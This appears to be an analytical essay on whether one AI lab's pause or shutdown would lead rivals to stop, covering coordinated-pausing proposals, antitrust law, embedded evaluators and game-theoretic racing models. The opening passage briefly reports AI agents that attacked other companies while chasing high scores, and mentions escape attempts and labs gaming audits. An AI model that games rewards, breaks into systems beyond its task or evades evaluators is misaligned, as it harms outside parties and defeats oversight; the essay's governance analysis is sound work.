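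Their next steps were closer to Shlegeris's prediction. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work throughout the pause, Fortune (2026) reported, and released GPT-6 Astra in early September. According to Nolan, both companies traced part of the problem to their reinforcement learning environments and built new monitoring tools. Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, described agents that were trying to get a high score and did not find a longer-term scheme. A company can treat that behavior as a fault to repair, which makes it easier to resume the paused work.

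OpenAI was also under unusually strong pressure. Its agents had attacked other companies, so it could hardly treat the matter as internal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites another reason for slowing, early evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. An escape attempt that a lab caught in time and kept private would create much less pressure to stop.

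In September, Amodei wrote that every frontier developer, including his own company, should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. This is some evidence that competitors don't always dismiss each other's warnings. But he proposed pacing, and specified that this did not mean halting model training.

### An argument that every lab can use

The obvious objection is that every lab can make this argument. Each may believe that it is more careful than its competitors, and so, as Felstead observes, each concludes that it should keep going. They can't all be the most careful, but to use the argument, a lab only has to think that whoever would overtake it is worse.

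As models become more powerful, the prospect of a careless company in the lead becomes more frightening, so a lab will find this argument for continuing most persuasive when stopping matters most. Labs also might not know whom they would be yielding to. In the discussion of Shlegeris's 2025 post, one participant pointed out that companies keep important information about their capabilities private, which makes it hard for any of them to tell who is far ahead.

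In some people's eyes, Anthropic made this worse by loosening its policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the company thought it had broken its commitments, and sums up the likely effect on other labs: "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" By the logic of the race to the top, a leader that gives up a commitment should make other labs less likely to commit.

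Anthropic's defenders can reply that if every lab reasons this way and the result is terrible, that is a good reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that any one lab would improve matters by stopping without one. They can also deny that the argument justifies continuing forever, because it depends on the belief that a careful developer can make AI reasonably safe. Amodei holds that belief, but writes that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

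By saying Anthropic would stop if he lost faith in safe AI, Amodei concedes that a lab can have reasons to stop that don't depend on what its rivals do. If a lone shutdown changed only who leads, stopping would be just as futile after he lost faith as before, because somebody else would still build the AI.

As a safeguard, though, the promise is weak. Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change his mind or who would judge it, although Anthropic wrote in its June essay that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The condition is also very demanding, because a company could find that its latest model was dangerous and have no idea how to fix it in time, yet still believe that somebody could build AI safely with enough care.

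Anthropic has shown that it will accept some delay without being forced to. Lotz reported that the six-week postponement was not a response to any security incident and that Amodei said the company would extend it if necessary. This is good evidence that competition doesn't rule out all restraint, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would stop if that meant losing the lead for good.

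## The view that a shutdown works only if others have agreed to follow

A lab that would like to stop, but only if it can keep its place in the field, needs to know that its rivals would stop too. People who hold this view think the lab has to get that assurance before anyone builds a dangerous model. The labs would agree that if one of them finds a dangerous capability, they will all pause related work. If one lab then stopped, the others would follow because they had promised to, whether or not its example persuaded them.

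Labs can more easily promise to follow another lab's shutdown before any model has failed a safety test. In January, three labs might each accept such a rule because none knows whose model will fail first. If one model fails in March, the other two labs can see which customers they would win by carrying on. Labs that prefer to stop when others stop (the players in an assurance game) might keep their word if they could check on each other. A lab that would rather lead would also need to face a penalty for breaking its promise.

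### How coordinated pausing would work

The fullest plan of this kind comes from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, where Alaga and Schuett wrote *Coordinated pausing* in 2023. It has five steps:

1. The developer or an outside body tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding weaknesses in software or helping someone make a biological weapon.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. The developer also restricts access to similar models already in use and publishes no related research.
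3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause the same kinds of work on their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, works out why it failed, makes it safer and adds controls on its use.
5. Developers resume only when they reach a safety threshold.

The pause Schuett describes differs mainly in its trigger from the one the Future of Life Institute proposed in its 2023 letter. The institute asked every lab to stop for six months, whatever its models could do. In an interview for Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* (2023), Schuett said that labs would pause only after a model failed specific tests, and that the length of the pause would not be arbitrary. There might also be many pauses, as labs found more dangerous systems.

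The agreement depends heavily on what counts as failing a test and which models count as similar, and Alaga and Schuett leave both questions open. They want a high bar for failure because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that a dangerous model passes. Similarity might depend on a model's architecture, size, training data or computing power. A narrow definition would let a rival change one of these and carry on, while a broad one would stop a lot of harmless work and make labs less willing to sign up. Participants also couldn't publish the weights of frontier models, because nobody can restrict access to a model once anyone can download it.

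During the pause, researchers would study a model that is actually dangerous. Alaga and Schuett expect this to be more valuable than much of the earlier work on theory and toy models. Amodei now makes a similar case for slowing down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive people much or mount cyberattacks, but he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

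Labs may find it harder to agree on when to restart. Alaga and Schuett suggest setting the bar for resuming higher than the bar for pausing. They expect that if each lab decides for itself, the others will want to resume before the lab whose model failed does. They concede that they have no empirical evidence for the scheme's benefits, only arguments about what seems plausible.

### One failed test, four sets of rules

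Suppose lab A's new model fails a test in March by breaking into a well-defended computer network without human help. Lab B is halfway through training a model of about the same size, and lab C plans to release a slightly smaller one in April. What B and C must do depends on which of four versions of the scheme is in force.

Under voluntary pausing, labs A, B and C don't have to do anything. The public expects A to publish its results and pause, and B and C then come under pressure to pause too. Since nobody has promised anything, it is hard to say what would count as cheating, but each lab can easily avoid pausing. A can choose a less demanding test or keep quiet about the result. B can say that its model is too different to be affected, and C can release in April and run the tests later.

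Voluntary pausing is the closest of the four to what Dickens hopes for, because it relies on other people's reactions. Alaga and Schuett like it least. It needs no contract or law, and a single incident might cause enough outcry to make it work. But they think money, prestige and national interest could outweigh public pressure, and one developer who ignored that pressure might cause severe harm. They think each pause could make stricter rules easier to pass, but they warn against overstating this effect, because politicians would probably already know about the danger if models were failing such tests.

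Under a pausing agreement, the three labs have signed a contract. An outside body tests the models, and A has to tell B and C about the failure. If their models count as similar to A's, B then has to stop its training run and C has to call off the April release. The labs decide together when to resume, an arbitrator settles disputes, and a lab that breaks the contract pays a penalty. A could cheat by delaying the notice. B could deny that its model is similar and keep training while the arbitrator decides. C could release its model and pay the penalty if it expected to earn more from sales, because in many countries it is very difficult to force a company to keep a promise. Alaga and Schuett would tie penalties to revenue to make this unprofitable. They doubt, though, that labs would sign such a contract, and they dislike leaving a matter of public safety to private companies.

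With a mutual auditor, each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which tests lab A's model, tells labs B and C if it fails, and decides when everyone may resume. B and C have to stop the same work as under a joint contract. A's best chance to cheat is to train its model to pass the test, or to release a different version from the one the auditor saw. Outsiders audited a different version of GPT-4 from the one OpenAI released. An auditor could detect a swap by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. B could keep improving its model's capabilities in the name of safety research, since some techniques that make a model safer also make it more capable. C could refine its methods on small models and make a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends.

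Alaga and Schuett find this version especially promising, as a compromise between what would be good for society and what labs might accept. But it gives the auditor a great deal of power, since one judgement could cost a lab billions of dollars. If labs chose their own auditors, as they might prefer, they would have to agree on what counts as failing several different tests, and a lab that had fallen behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up.

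If the law requires pauses, A has to report the failure to a regulator, which alerts B and C and asks them to suspend similar work. The regulator can investigate, impose fines and decide when work resumes. Alaga and Schuett expect the best compliance from this version, and it is the only one that gives a democratic government a say in the decision. But laws take time to pass, and labs may lobby for weak ones. A might argue that its model falls outside the legal definition of a frontier model. B might hide a training run from inspectors, and the law might not apply to C if C is in another country. The regulator could also be reluctant to act against an industry that its own government wants to promote.

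### From proposal to practice

Coordinated pausing is still only a proposal, though it had some support in principle. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But labs wrote individual safety plans instead of making a joint promise. In a statement on the Paris AI summit, Anthropic counted more than 16 companies that had committed to follow such plans. These plans can cover what a company does when its own model fails a test, but to follow a rival, the company would also need a rule for what to do when another company's model fails.

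METR is the closest thing to a mutual auditor so far. Alaga and Schuett thought it the only organisation able to do the job when it was called ARC Evals. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which, over the same few weeks, it assessed the risk from AI agents that four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, use internally. But the four companies have not jointly promised to pause if one of them does badly.

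The law has begun to cover testing. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report on their models' capabilities and risks. Anthropic also wants the law to require developers to use an independent evaluator. A duty to test would make A more likely to discover the danger in March, but it would not by itself make B and C stop.

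### When an agreement to pause is unlawful

Competitors who agree to stop making something risk breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. But they condemn a few kinds outright, whatever the companies' reasons. These include agreements to limit output, because companies that restrict supply together can usually raise prices.

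A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, since the labs would be promising each other not to develop or release products. They would say they were doing it for safety, but a court might not accept that as a defence. Felstead's nearest precedent is a 1978 case in which an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this as an assault on "the basic policy of the Sherman Act", which assumes that competition produces better results.

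In the example, B and C run little legal risk if each reads about A's failure and decides alone to pause, because they have not agreed on anything. Signing a contract with A to pause would carry a large risk, and Schuett told Marketplace that a direct agreement of this kind was "probably just illegal". Separate contracts with an auditor are easier to defend, but one lab's failure would still hold back another lab's products, so a court could treat the auditor as a go-between for the same agreement.

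Felstead points out that the terms that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, notices, checks and penalties, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. This is awkward for the third view because the law is least restrictive of lone, uncoordinated pauses, which supporters of this view expect to fail.

A court might be more lenient with AI labs than it was with the engineers, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no dealings with the labs. But a lab's lawyers have to consider what happens if it isn't. The lab could face years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, class actions, and suits by state attorneys general. That risk could stop a lab from signing, even if it would probably win.

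The surest way to make a joint pause lawful is for Congress to require it. Labs that stopped at capability thresholds set by statute would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, could also publish guidance on when they would apply the rule of reason to a safety pause. They have opened an inquiry into collaboration among competitors, and several respondents asked them to protect safety work between AI labs. Guidance would help, but it would not stop a state attorney general or a private company from suing.

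Under current law, each lab could publish its own promise to pause, as long as it didn't discuss the promise with its rivals first. Alaga and Schuett suggest this partly because of European Union law, which has a similar ban on agreements that restrict competition. Such promises would be better than nothing, but no lab could hold another to them. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to a binding private agreement, but not much of one to a government-imposed pause.

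### Checking that a rival has stopped

Even a lawful agreement would be of little use if one lab couldn't tell whether another had stopped. Labs train their models in data centres that outsiders can't enter, and the machines might keep running during a pause. Alaga and Schuett cite advice that labs should plan ahead to use the spare computing capacity for other projects.

The main answer so far is the embedded evaluator. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why a visit at the end of training is not enough. Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its release, which was too late to catch the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. A company might also use a dangerous model internally long before releasing it. The risk depends on the company as well as the model, for example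 on how much of the model's activity the company's monitors cover. Apollo has been working to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument seems right.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. A Ukrainian report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) (roughly, "Anthropic lets independent researchers look under the bonnet with employee-level access"), describes the terms. Six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can make them remove details in narrow categories, such as customer data and information about model architectures. METR may say publicly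 whether it thinks a removal was justified.

People with this access should be able to confirm a good deal about a pause, such as whether a particular training run has stopped and whether its staff have moved to other work. They could also check smaller promises, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research. They would have a fair chance of hearing if colleagues were quietly working around the rules, though a lab determined to deceive them might keep a project on computers they didn't know about.

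They would find it much harder to judge whether a model was safe enough for work to resume. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a comparably difficult question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this information was confidential and could accelerate other developers.

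It is reasonable to keep secrets from other developers, but those developers would need convincing before they joined a pause, and they would have to take METR's word. That may be enough for a simple fact, such as whether a training run has stopped, which METR could report without revealing any secrets. It is less satisfactory for a judgement about how dangerous a model is.

Some critics don't think METR's word should count for much. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. METR says on its website that it relies on donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies do give it access to their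 models and tokens to run them.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and threatens large fines. Karpf also expects evaluators to be paid badly compared with the lab employees they sit beside, and to end up applying for jobs at the lab.

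These are good reasons not to rely on evaluators to stop a lab from breaking an agreement. They matter less if the aim is to detect a breach. An evaluator who can't halt a training run can still report it publicly, and a lab that expelled its evaluators during a pause would look as if it had something to hide. But evaluators see only the lab that lets them in. If A has them and B doesn't, A can show that it has stopped but learns nothing about B.

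### Amodei's three steps

Embedded evaluators are the first part of the plan that Amodei published in September 2026, which Altman and Musk soon welcomed. It has three steps:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

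A lab can bring in evaluators with only the evaluators' consent, as Anthropic did, but this doesn't slow anybody down. The steps that would slow everybody down need wider agreement. Coordination among democracies needs the agreement of rival companies, and Amodei writes that some useful forms of it are legally challenging and will need government support. Global coordination needs the consent of foreign governments, above all China's.

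The plan also differs from coordinated pausing. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, labs could go as fast as they liked until a model failed a test, and would then stop. Amodei wants labs to go more slowly all the time but keep training. A speed limit works even when nobody has noticed a danger, and it doesn't require a company to give up its main business overnight. But if A withdrew a dangerous model, B and C could carry on at the permitted speed unless the common standards also required them to stop.

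By November, companies had signed the White House accord, promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Basu (2026) summed up its terms partly as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Amodei then outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. This would make much of his plan a legal duty, which Alaga and Schuett thought pausing should eventually become too.

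An American law still wouldn't cover China. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett thought people were too worried that Chinese companies would catch up during a pause. They expected American pauses to be short and export controls on chips to hold Chinese companies back, and they thought those companies had less incentive to build frontier models. The last reason is weaker now that Chinese labs are some months behind the leaders and keep releasing strong models. The Toda Peace Institute argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance must extend beyond a coalition of democracies. It wants the United Nations to start work on verification, drawing on decades of experience with arms control.

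### Would a pause protect the leading companies?

An agreement to pause could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". This appeals to developers but worries critics. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race and argues that all of his proposals would benefit it. For example, the government would make other companies adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

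Alaga and Schuett consider a cruder abuse, in which a leading lab dishonestly triggers a pause to delay its competitors. They reply that labs should run the tests openly enough for other researchers to check them, and that whistleblowers should have a way to report manipulation. Faking a failed test would probably take the cooperation of several teams, and somebody might talk. This is a decent answer to fraud, but a leading lab could also benefit from an honest pause, because if everyone stops in March and restarts in June, the lab that was ahead will probably still be ahead.

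How much the leader benefits from a pause depends on which models count as similar. If the pause covers only models about as capable as A's, a lab with a much weaker model can keep improving it and narrow the gap. If the pause covers every large training run, the gap stays the same. A rule based on capability is therefore better for smaller companies, but it also lets more labs get close to the dangerous capability while A is still working out what went wrong.

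The other way to limit the advantage is to keep the leading companies from writing the rules. Karpf wants the government to regulate, not the industry. Felstead is more sympathetic to a joint pause but wants only a narrow exemption from antitrust law, with conditions that stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. Under either proposal, the labs would have to wait for officials to act. If A's model failed its test before then, B and C would have no binding duty to stop.

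## What rivals stand to gain or lose, and what a shutdown tells them

A lab not bound by any agreement will stop after a competitor's shutdown only if stopping looks better than continuing. That depends on what it could earn by continuing, how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and whether news of the shutdown has changed that estimate. A worked example shows how these factors combine. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real risk.

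### Two labs and a shared danger

Labs A and B are each building a powerful model. A lab that finishes alone wins a market worth 100, and if both finish, each gets 50. If both stop until they know how to build the model safely, each gets 40, because the profits arrive later. A catastrophe costs each lab 1,000, whichever lab causes it. The chance of a catastrophe is q if one lab continues and q plus 2 percentage points if both do. A lab that stops alone earns 0 and still bears the risk from the other lab.

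Suppose q is 2% and A has stopped. B gets 40 if it also stops and expects 80 if it continues (100 minus 2% of 1,000). If A has not stopped, B expects −20 from stopping and 10 from continuing (50 minus 4% of 1,000). B does better by continuing in either case, and so does A. Both therefore continue and expect 10 each, although they would get 40 each if both stopped, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

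Now suppose q is 10%. If A has stopped, B expects 0 from continuing (100 − 100) and 40 from stopping, so it stops. If A continues, B expects −70 from continuing and −100 from stopping, so it continues. Each lab now wants to match the other, as in Carlsmith's assurance game between two countries.

| What the labs do | B's expected payoff if q is 2% | B's expected payoff if q is 10% |
|---|---|---|
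| Both stop | 40 | 40 |
| A stops, B continues | 80 | 0 |
| A continues, B stops | −20 | −100 |
| Both continue | 10 | −70 |

Once A has stopped, B gets 40 if it also stops and 100 minus 1,000 times q if it continues. These payoffs are equal when q is 6%, so B stops if q is higher than that. If q is lower, B continues and A loses the market to B.

If A is still racing, though, B gains 30 by racing too, however large q is, because it gets half the market, worth 50, and adds 2 points of risk, which lower its expected payoff by 20. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a more elaborate model. Because the catastrophe falls on winner and loser alike, the players race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". They may race even when they expect to lose by it, as both labs do in the bottom right of the table. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*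 (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) although reaching it has negative expected value for them. So a greater danger makes each lab willing to stop if the other does, but doesn't by itself end the race, because one of them still has to stop first.

### How much the people in charge stand to lose

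Axios described the labs' position in July 2026 as "the classic prisoner's dilemma". A LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that this description is usually wrong. In the post's model, nothing happens if nobody builds superintelligence, and a side that builds it either wins or loses control of it. If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma and becomes an assurance game once the chance of losing control passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

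The post was a reply to people like Hunter Ash, who had argued online that rivals could deter each other from building only if the risk were well above 50%. That figure is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. That seems implausible if the catastrophe is human extinction, but one commenter said that someone running a lab may value winning enormously because they expect superintelligence to let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age.

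A better objection, quoted in the post, comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, who thinks any arms control would be extremely unstable because "breakout" is too easy. His objection is about whether each side can trust the other to stay stopped, so it doesn't turn the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. But a lab that fears a secret breakout may race anyway. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the contest between states a "trust dilemma" for much the same reason. They assume that states put survival first and conclude that cooperation to control superintelligence is the better choice.

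Whether a lab follows also depends on how much it values the joint delay. A lab with plenty of cash and a popular product might well value it at 40. One that is losing billions of dollars a quarter might value it at only 10, and would then follow only if q were above 9%. Two labs could therefore agree exactly about the danger and still make different decisions about whether to follow.

### When a third lab carries on

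Suppose a third lab, C, will continue whatever A and B do, perhaps because its leaders think the danger is imaginary. If B stops after A does, C takes the whole market, and B gets nothing and still bears the risk. If B continues, it shares the market with C and gets 50, minus 20 for the extra risk. B is therefore 30 better off continuing, whatever q is. C's decision to continue removes B's reason to stop, even if A has completely convinced B of the danger.

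This conclusion depends on B adding little to the danger. If B's work raised the chance of a catastrophe by more than 5 percentage points, B would do better to stop despite C. That might be true if C were years behind rather than close, because B's stopping would then cause a long delay.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three labs. Each lab divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. A lab that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all three businesses. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capabilities.

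One lab then cuts its capability research to almost nothing. The other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, because they gain slightly less from speed once a competitor has dropped out. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. A rule holding all three labs to the same low level would lower it to 6%, so the lone lab's cut achieves 27% of the reduction that the rule would.

That is much less than the rule achieves, but 18 points is still a large reduction in risk for one lab acting alone. Most of that reduction comes from Gan's assumption that each of the three labs contributes a third of the danger. By the same formula, the risk would have fallen to about 61% even if the other two had not slowed at all. If the danger instead depends mainly on the most advanced model anyone has, one lab's restraint removes very little of it while a close rival keeps going. The model also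 leaves out any persuasive effect of a shutdown, because all three labs know the risk from the start.

Gan is also more pessimistic than the two-lab example about voluntary pledges. A pledge wouldn't hold, because even after all three labs had slowed down, each would gain by speeding up again. In this model, a lab loses only its business in a catastrophe, and it considers only a third of the danger it adds. Executives who expected to die in the catastrophe would have much more reason to keep the pledge.

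Cutting the number of labs from three to two lowers the chance of catastrophe in Gan's race to 53%, which suggests that a closure could help even if nobody followed. But the comparison keeps each lab's computing power the same, whereas a real lab's chips and staff would probably go to its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed and still find that dividing them among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. This gives some reason to think fewer labs would be safer even if the remaining ones took over all of the closed lab's resources.

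### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models how the number of teams racing to build the first powerful AI affects the risk of disaster. Each team has a random level of ability and then chooses how careful to be, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its ability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. The winner's caution is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a caution of 0.7 leaves a 30% chance of disaster.

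A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if another team succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Each team chooses the level of caution that serves it best given what the others do. If ability and corner-cutting count equally, enmity is 1, and no team knows any team's ability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. Each extra competitor makes a team less likely to win at its present level of caution, so the team has less to lose by cutting corners.

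The risk rises when all the teams can see each other's ability, from 50% to 67% with two teams. A leader that is far ahead can be careful, but one that sees a rival close behind cuts its precautions until the rival no longer finds it worth competing. Teams can't react this way if they don't know how close their rivals are.

The first result is mildly encouraging about a shutdown, because a race usually becomes safer when it goes from three teams to two. But extra teams can reduce the risk if teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams take chances in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. The second result is a reason for caution in announcing a shutdown, because if A explains its decision by describing what its model could do, B and C may learn how close they are to the same capability, and to each other.

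Several of the model's assumptions don't fit a shutdown, however. No team can stop, and somebody always builds the AI, so the model can show what happens when a competitor disappears but not whether the others would stop too. The teams also start out identical apart from ability, which leaves out the main worry about a lone shutdown, that the most careful lab would be the one to leave. And every team already knows exactly how much risk it runs by cutting corners, so it can't learn anything about the danger from a shutdown.

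### What a rival learns from a shutdown

Real labs don't know q and have to guess. Suppose B gives a 20% chance that q is 10% and an 80% chance that it is 2%. Its expected q is then 3.6%, well below the 6% at which it would follow A. (B's expected payoff falls in a straight line as q rises, so only the average matters.)

B also thinks A would have a 30% chance of shutting down if q were 10% and a 5% chance if q were 2%, since A might misread its own tests. In 1,000 situations like this, the danger is high in 200, and A shuts down in 60 of them. The danger is low in the other 800, and A shuts down in 40 of them. The danger is therefore high in 60 of the 100 shutdowns. When B sees A shut down, its expected q rises from 3.6% to 6.8%, so B shuts down too.

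Suppose instead that A might also stop for commercial reasons, and that this raises the 5% to 15%. A now shuts down in 120 of the 800 low-danger cases, so 60 of the 180 shutdowns are high-danger cases. B's expected q is about 4.7%, so B continues. Commercial motives would presumably raise the 30% a little too, but even at 37% B's expected q would be only about 5.1%.

A made the same announcement in both versions, but the versions differed in how much more likely a shutdown was when the danger was high than when it was low. B follows if it thinks high danger is at least as likely as low danger. It initially thought low danger was four times as likely, so it follows only if a shutdown is at least four times as likely when the danger is high. A shutdown was six times as likely in the first version, so B followed, but only twice as likely in the second, so B did not.

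A signal that requires a sacrifice works by raising that ratio. B might think there is a 40% chance that A would pause for two weeks if the danger were high, and a 20% chance if it were low. The ratio is only two, so B would carry on. B might put the chance that A would close for good at 3% if the danger were high and 0.1% if it were low, a ratio of 30. Closures would then be very rare, but if B saw one, its expected q would jump to about 9%. Dickens therefore seems right that a lab is more believable when it gives up more, as long as B can see what it is giving up.

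Published evidence can make up for doubts about motive. Suppose B suspects that A shut down its model for commercial reasons, and puts the chance of high danger at one in three. A then releases test results that are three times as likely if q is 10% as if it is 2%. This raises B's estimate to 60%, the same as it would have been if B had trusted A's motives.

B may also accept that A's model was dangerous but believe that its own is different. If B sees only an even chance that A's discovery applies to its own work, its expected q after a fully trusted shutdown is about 5.2%, and it continues. A press release would do little to change B's mind, but B might be convinced by a test it can run on its own model, provided that A can share the test without teaching B how to build what A feared.

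The cases suggest that a rival is more likely to believe a lab shut down a model because it was dangerous if the lab gives up a lot by stopping, provides evidence of the danger, and has no other reason to stop. Having no other reason may be the hardest condition for a lab to meet.

### When the lab may have been losing anyway

A lab about to run out of money gives up very little by closing. It also has a good reason to cite safety, which sounds much better than failure. If B thinks such a lab would have a 30% chance of closing in the dangerous case and a 25% chance in the safe one, the shutdown raises B's expected q only from 3.6% to about 3.8%.

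B would also want customers and investors to believe that A was failing, whether or not B believed it, so its public statements may not reflect what its leaders think. Because those leaders compete with A for customers, staff and chips, they can probably judge A's condition better than a member of parliament can. Suspicion that A was failing might therefore weaken a shutdown's effect on governments more than its effect on rivals.

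A lab may shut down a model for reasons other than danger or losing to rivals. It may want publicity, which critics accused OpenAI of seeking when it held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It may also want to calm public anger or limit its legal liability, and both motives could have applied to OpenAI's pause after its agents' break-ins in July 2026.

A lab can reduce these suspicions by stopping while its sales are growing and letting outsiders see its accounts. Even a bankrupt lab would give up money by deleting the model's weights instead of selling them, but deletion would also prevent anyone else from checking what was wrong with the model.

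### Who goes first

A has to decide whether to stop without knowing whether B will follow. When q is 10%, A gets 40 if it stops and B follows, −100 if it stops and B doesn't, and −70 if both carry on. Assuming that B wouldn't have stopped unprompted, A should stop first even if it thinks B probably won't follow, as long as it puts the chance that B will above about 21%.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this gamble with two firms that develop a technology and can each stop permanently. The danger comes from developing the technology further, so a firm can stop and still earn money from what it has already built. The model therefore fits a permanent halt to training better than it fits the closure of a company.

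If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the result strongly supports the view that a shutdown would spread. Beyond a certain point, the extra danger outweighs the extra profit, even for a firm that would have the frontier to itself. At that point, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes any further.

The result gets weaker when a firm takes time to learn that its rival has stopped. Until it finds out, it keeps improving, so the firm that stopped falls behind while the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster, each correctly expecting that the other would not react to a shutdown in time. With a short delay, both eventually stop, but each would prefer the other to stop first.

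Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that the rival would never stop. When the firms have little trust in each other, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects. With high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop very rarely race forever. The level of trust that counts as high can be low. In the paper's numerical example, if news were instant, a firm would stop first if it saw at least about a 5% chance that its rival was willing to stop. But the example assumes an extremely dangerous race. If its unit of time is a year, an unending race leads to disaster after about a year on average.

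Jack Clark of Anthropic summarised the paper as "trust, but verify" in the newsletter *Import AI 468* (2026) and compared it with nuclear arms control. That describes most of the paper fairly, but faster detection can also do harm. When two firms that moderately trust each other plan to stop on the same day, either may be tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. The sooner that proof would arrive, the less a firm loses by waiting, so the plan can fail.

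Labs can restart after a shutdown, unlike the firms in that model. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. Disaster becomes possible only when the better of the firms' two AI models gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, they can keep to the pace of safety research, and racing despite the danger is no longer stable. At levels in between, either outcome can last.

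The middle case shows why a lone slowdown can fail even when both firms would prefer to go slowly. In one example, the leader slows down and lets its rival catch up. If the rival then slows too, both are permanently safe. If the rival keeps racing, the leader gets a short period of safety but loses its lead, and ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had never slowed. That small loss is enough to make a profit-seeking leader race.

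In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the most advanced firm creates danger. When that danger is high, the leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never will, because there is no risk until the rival catches up. This result differs from the two-lab example, in which a lab always does better to race against a racing rival, because of the model's assumption about who creates the danger. A real leader with a long lead may be in something like the position of the model's leader, but one that is a few weeks ahead is not.

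Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see only each other's released models. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds, and the longer models stay hidden, the harder it is to keep the pace slow. They suggest embedded evaluators as a remedy. Information helps here but was harmful in *Racing to the Precipice*, because firms use it differently. Teams in that paper see who is close behind and cut corners once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and can punish a rival that speeds up.

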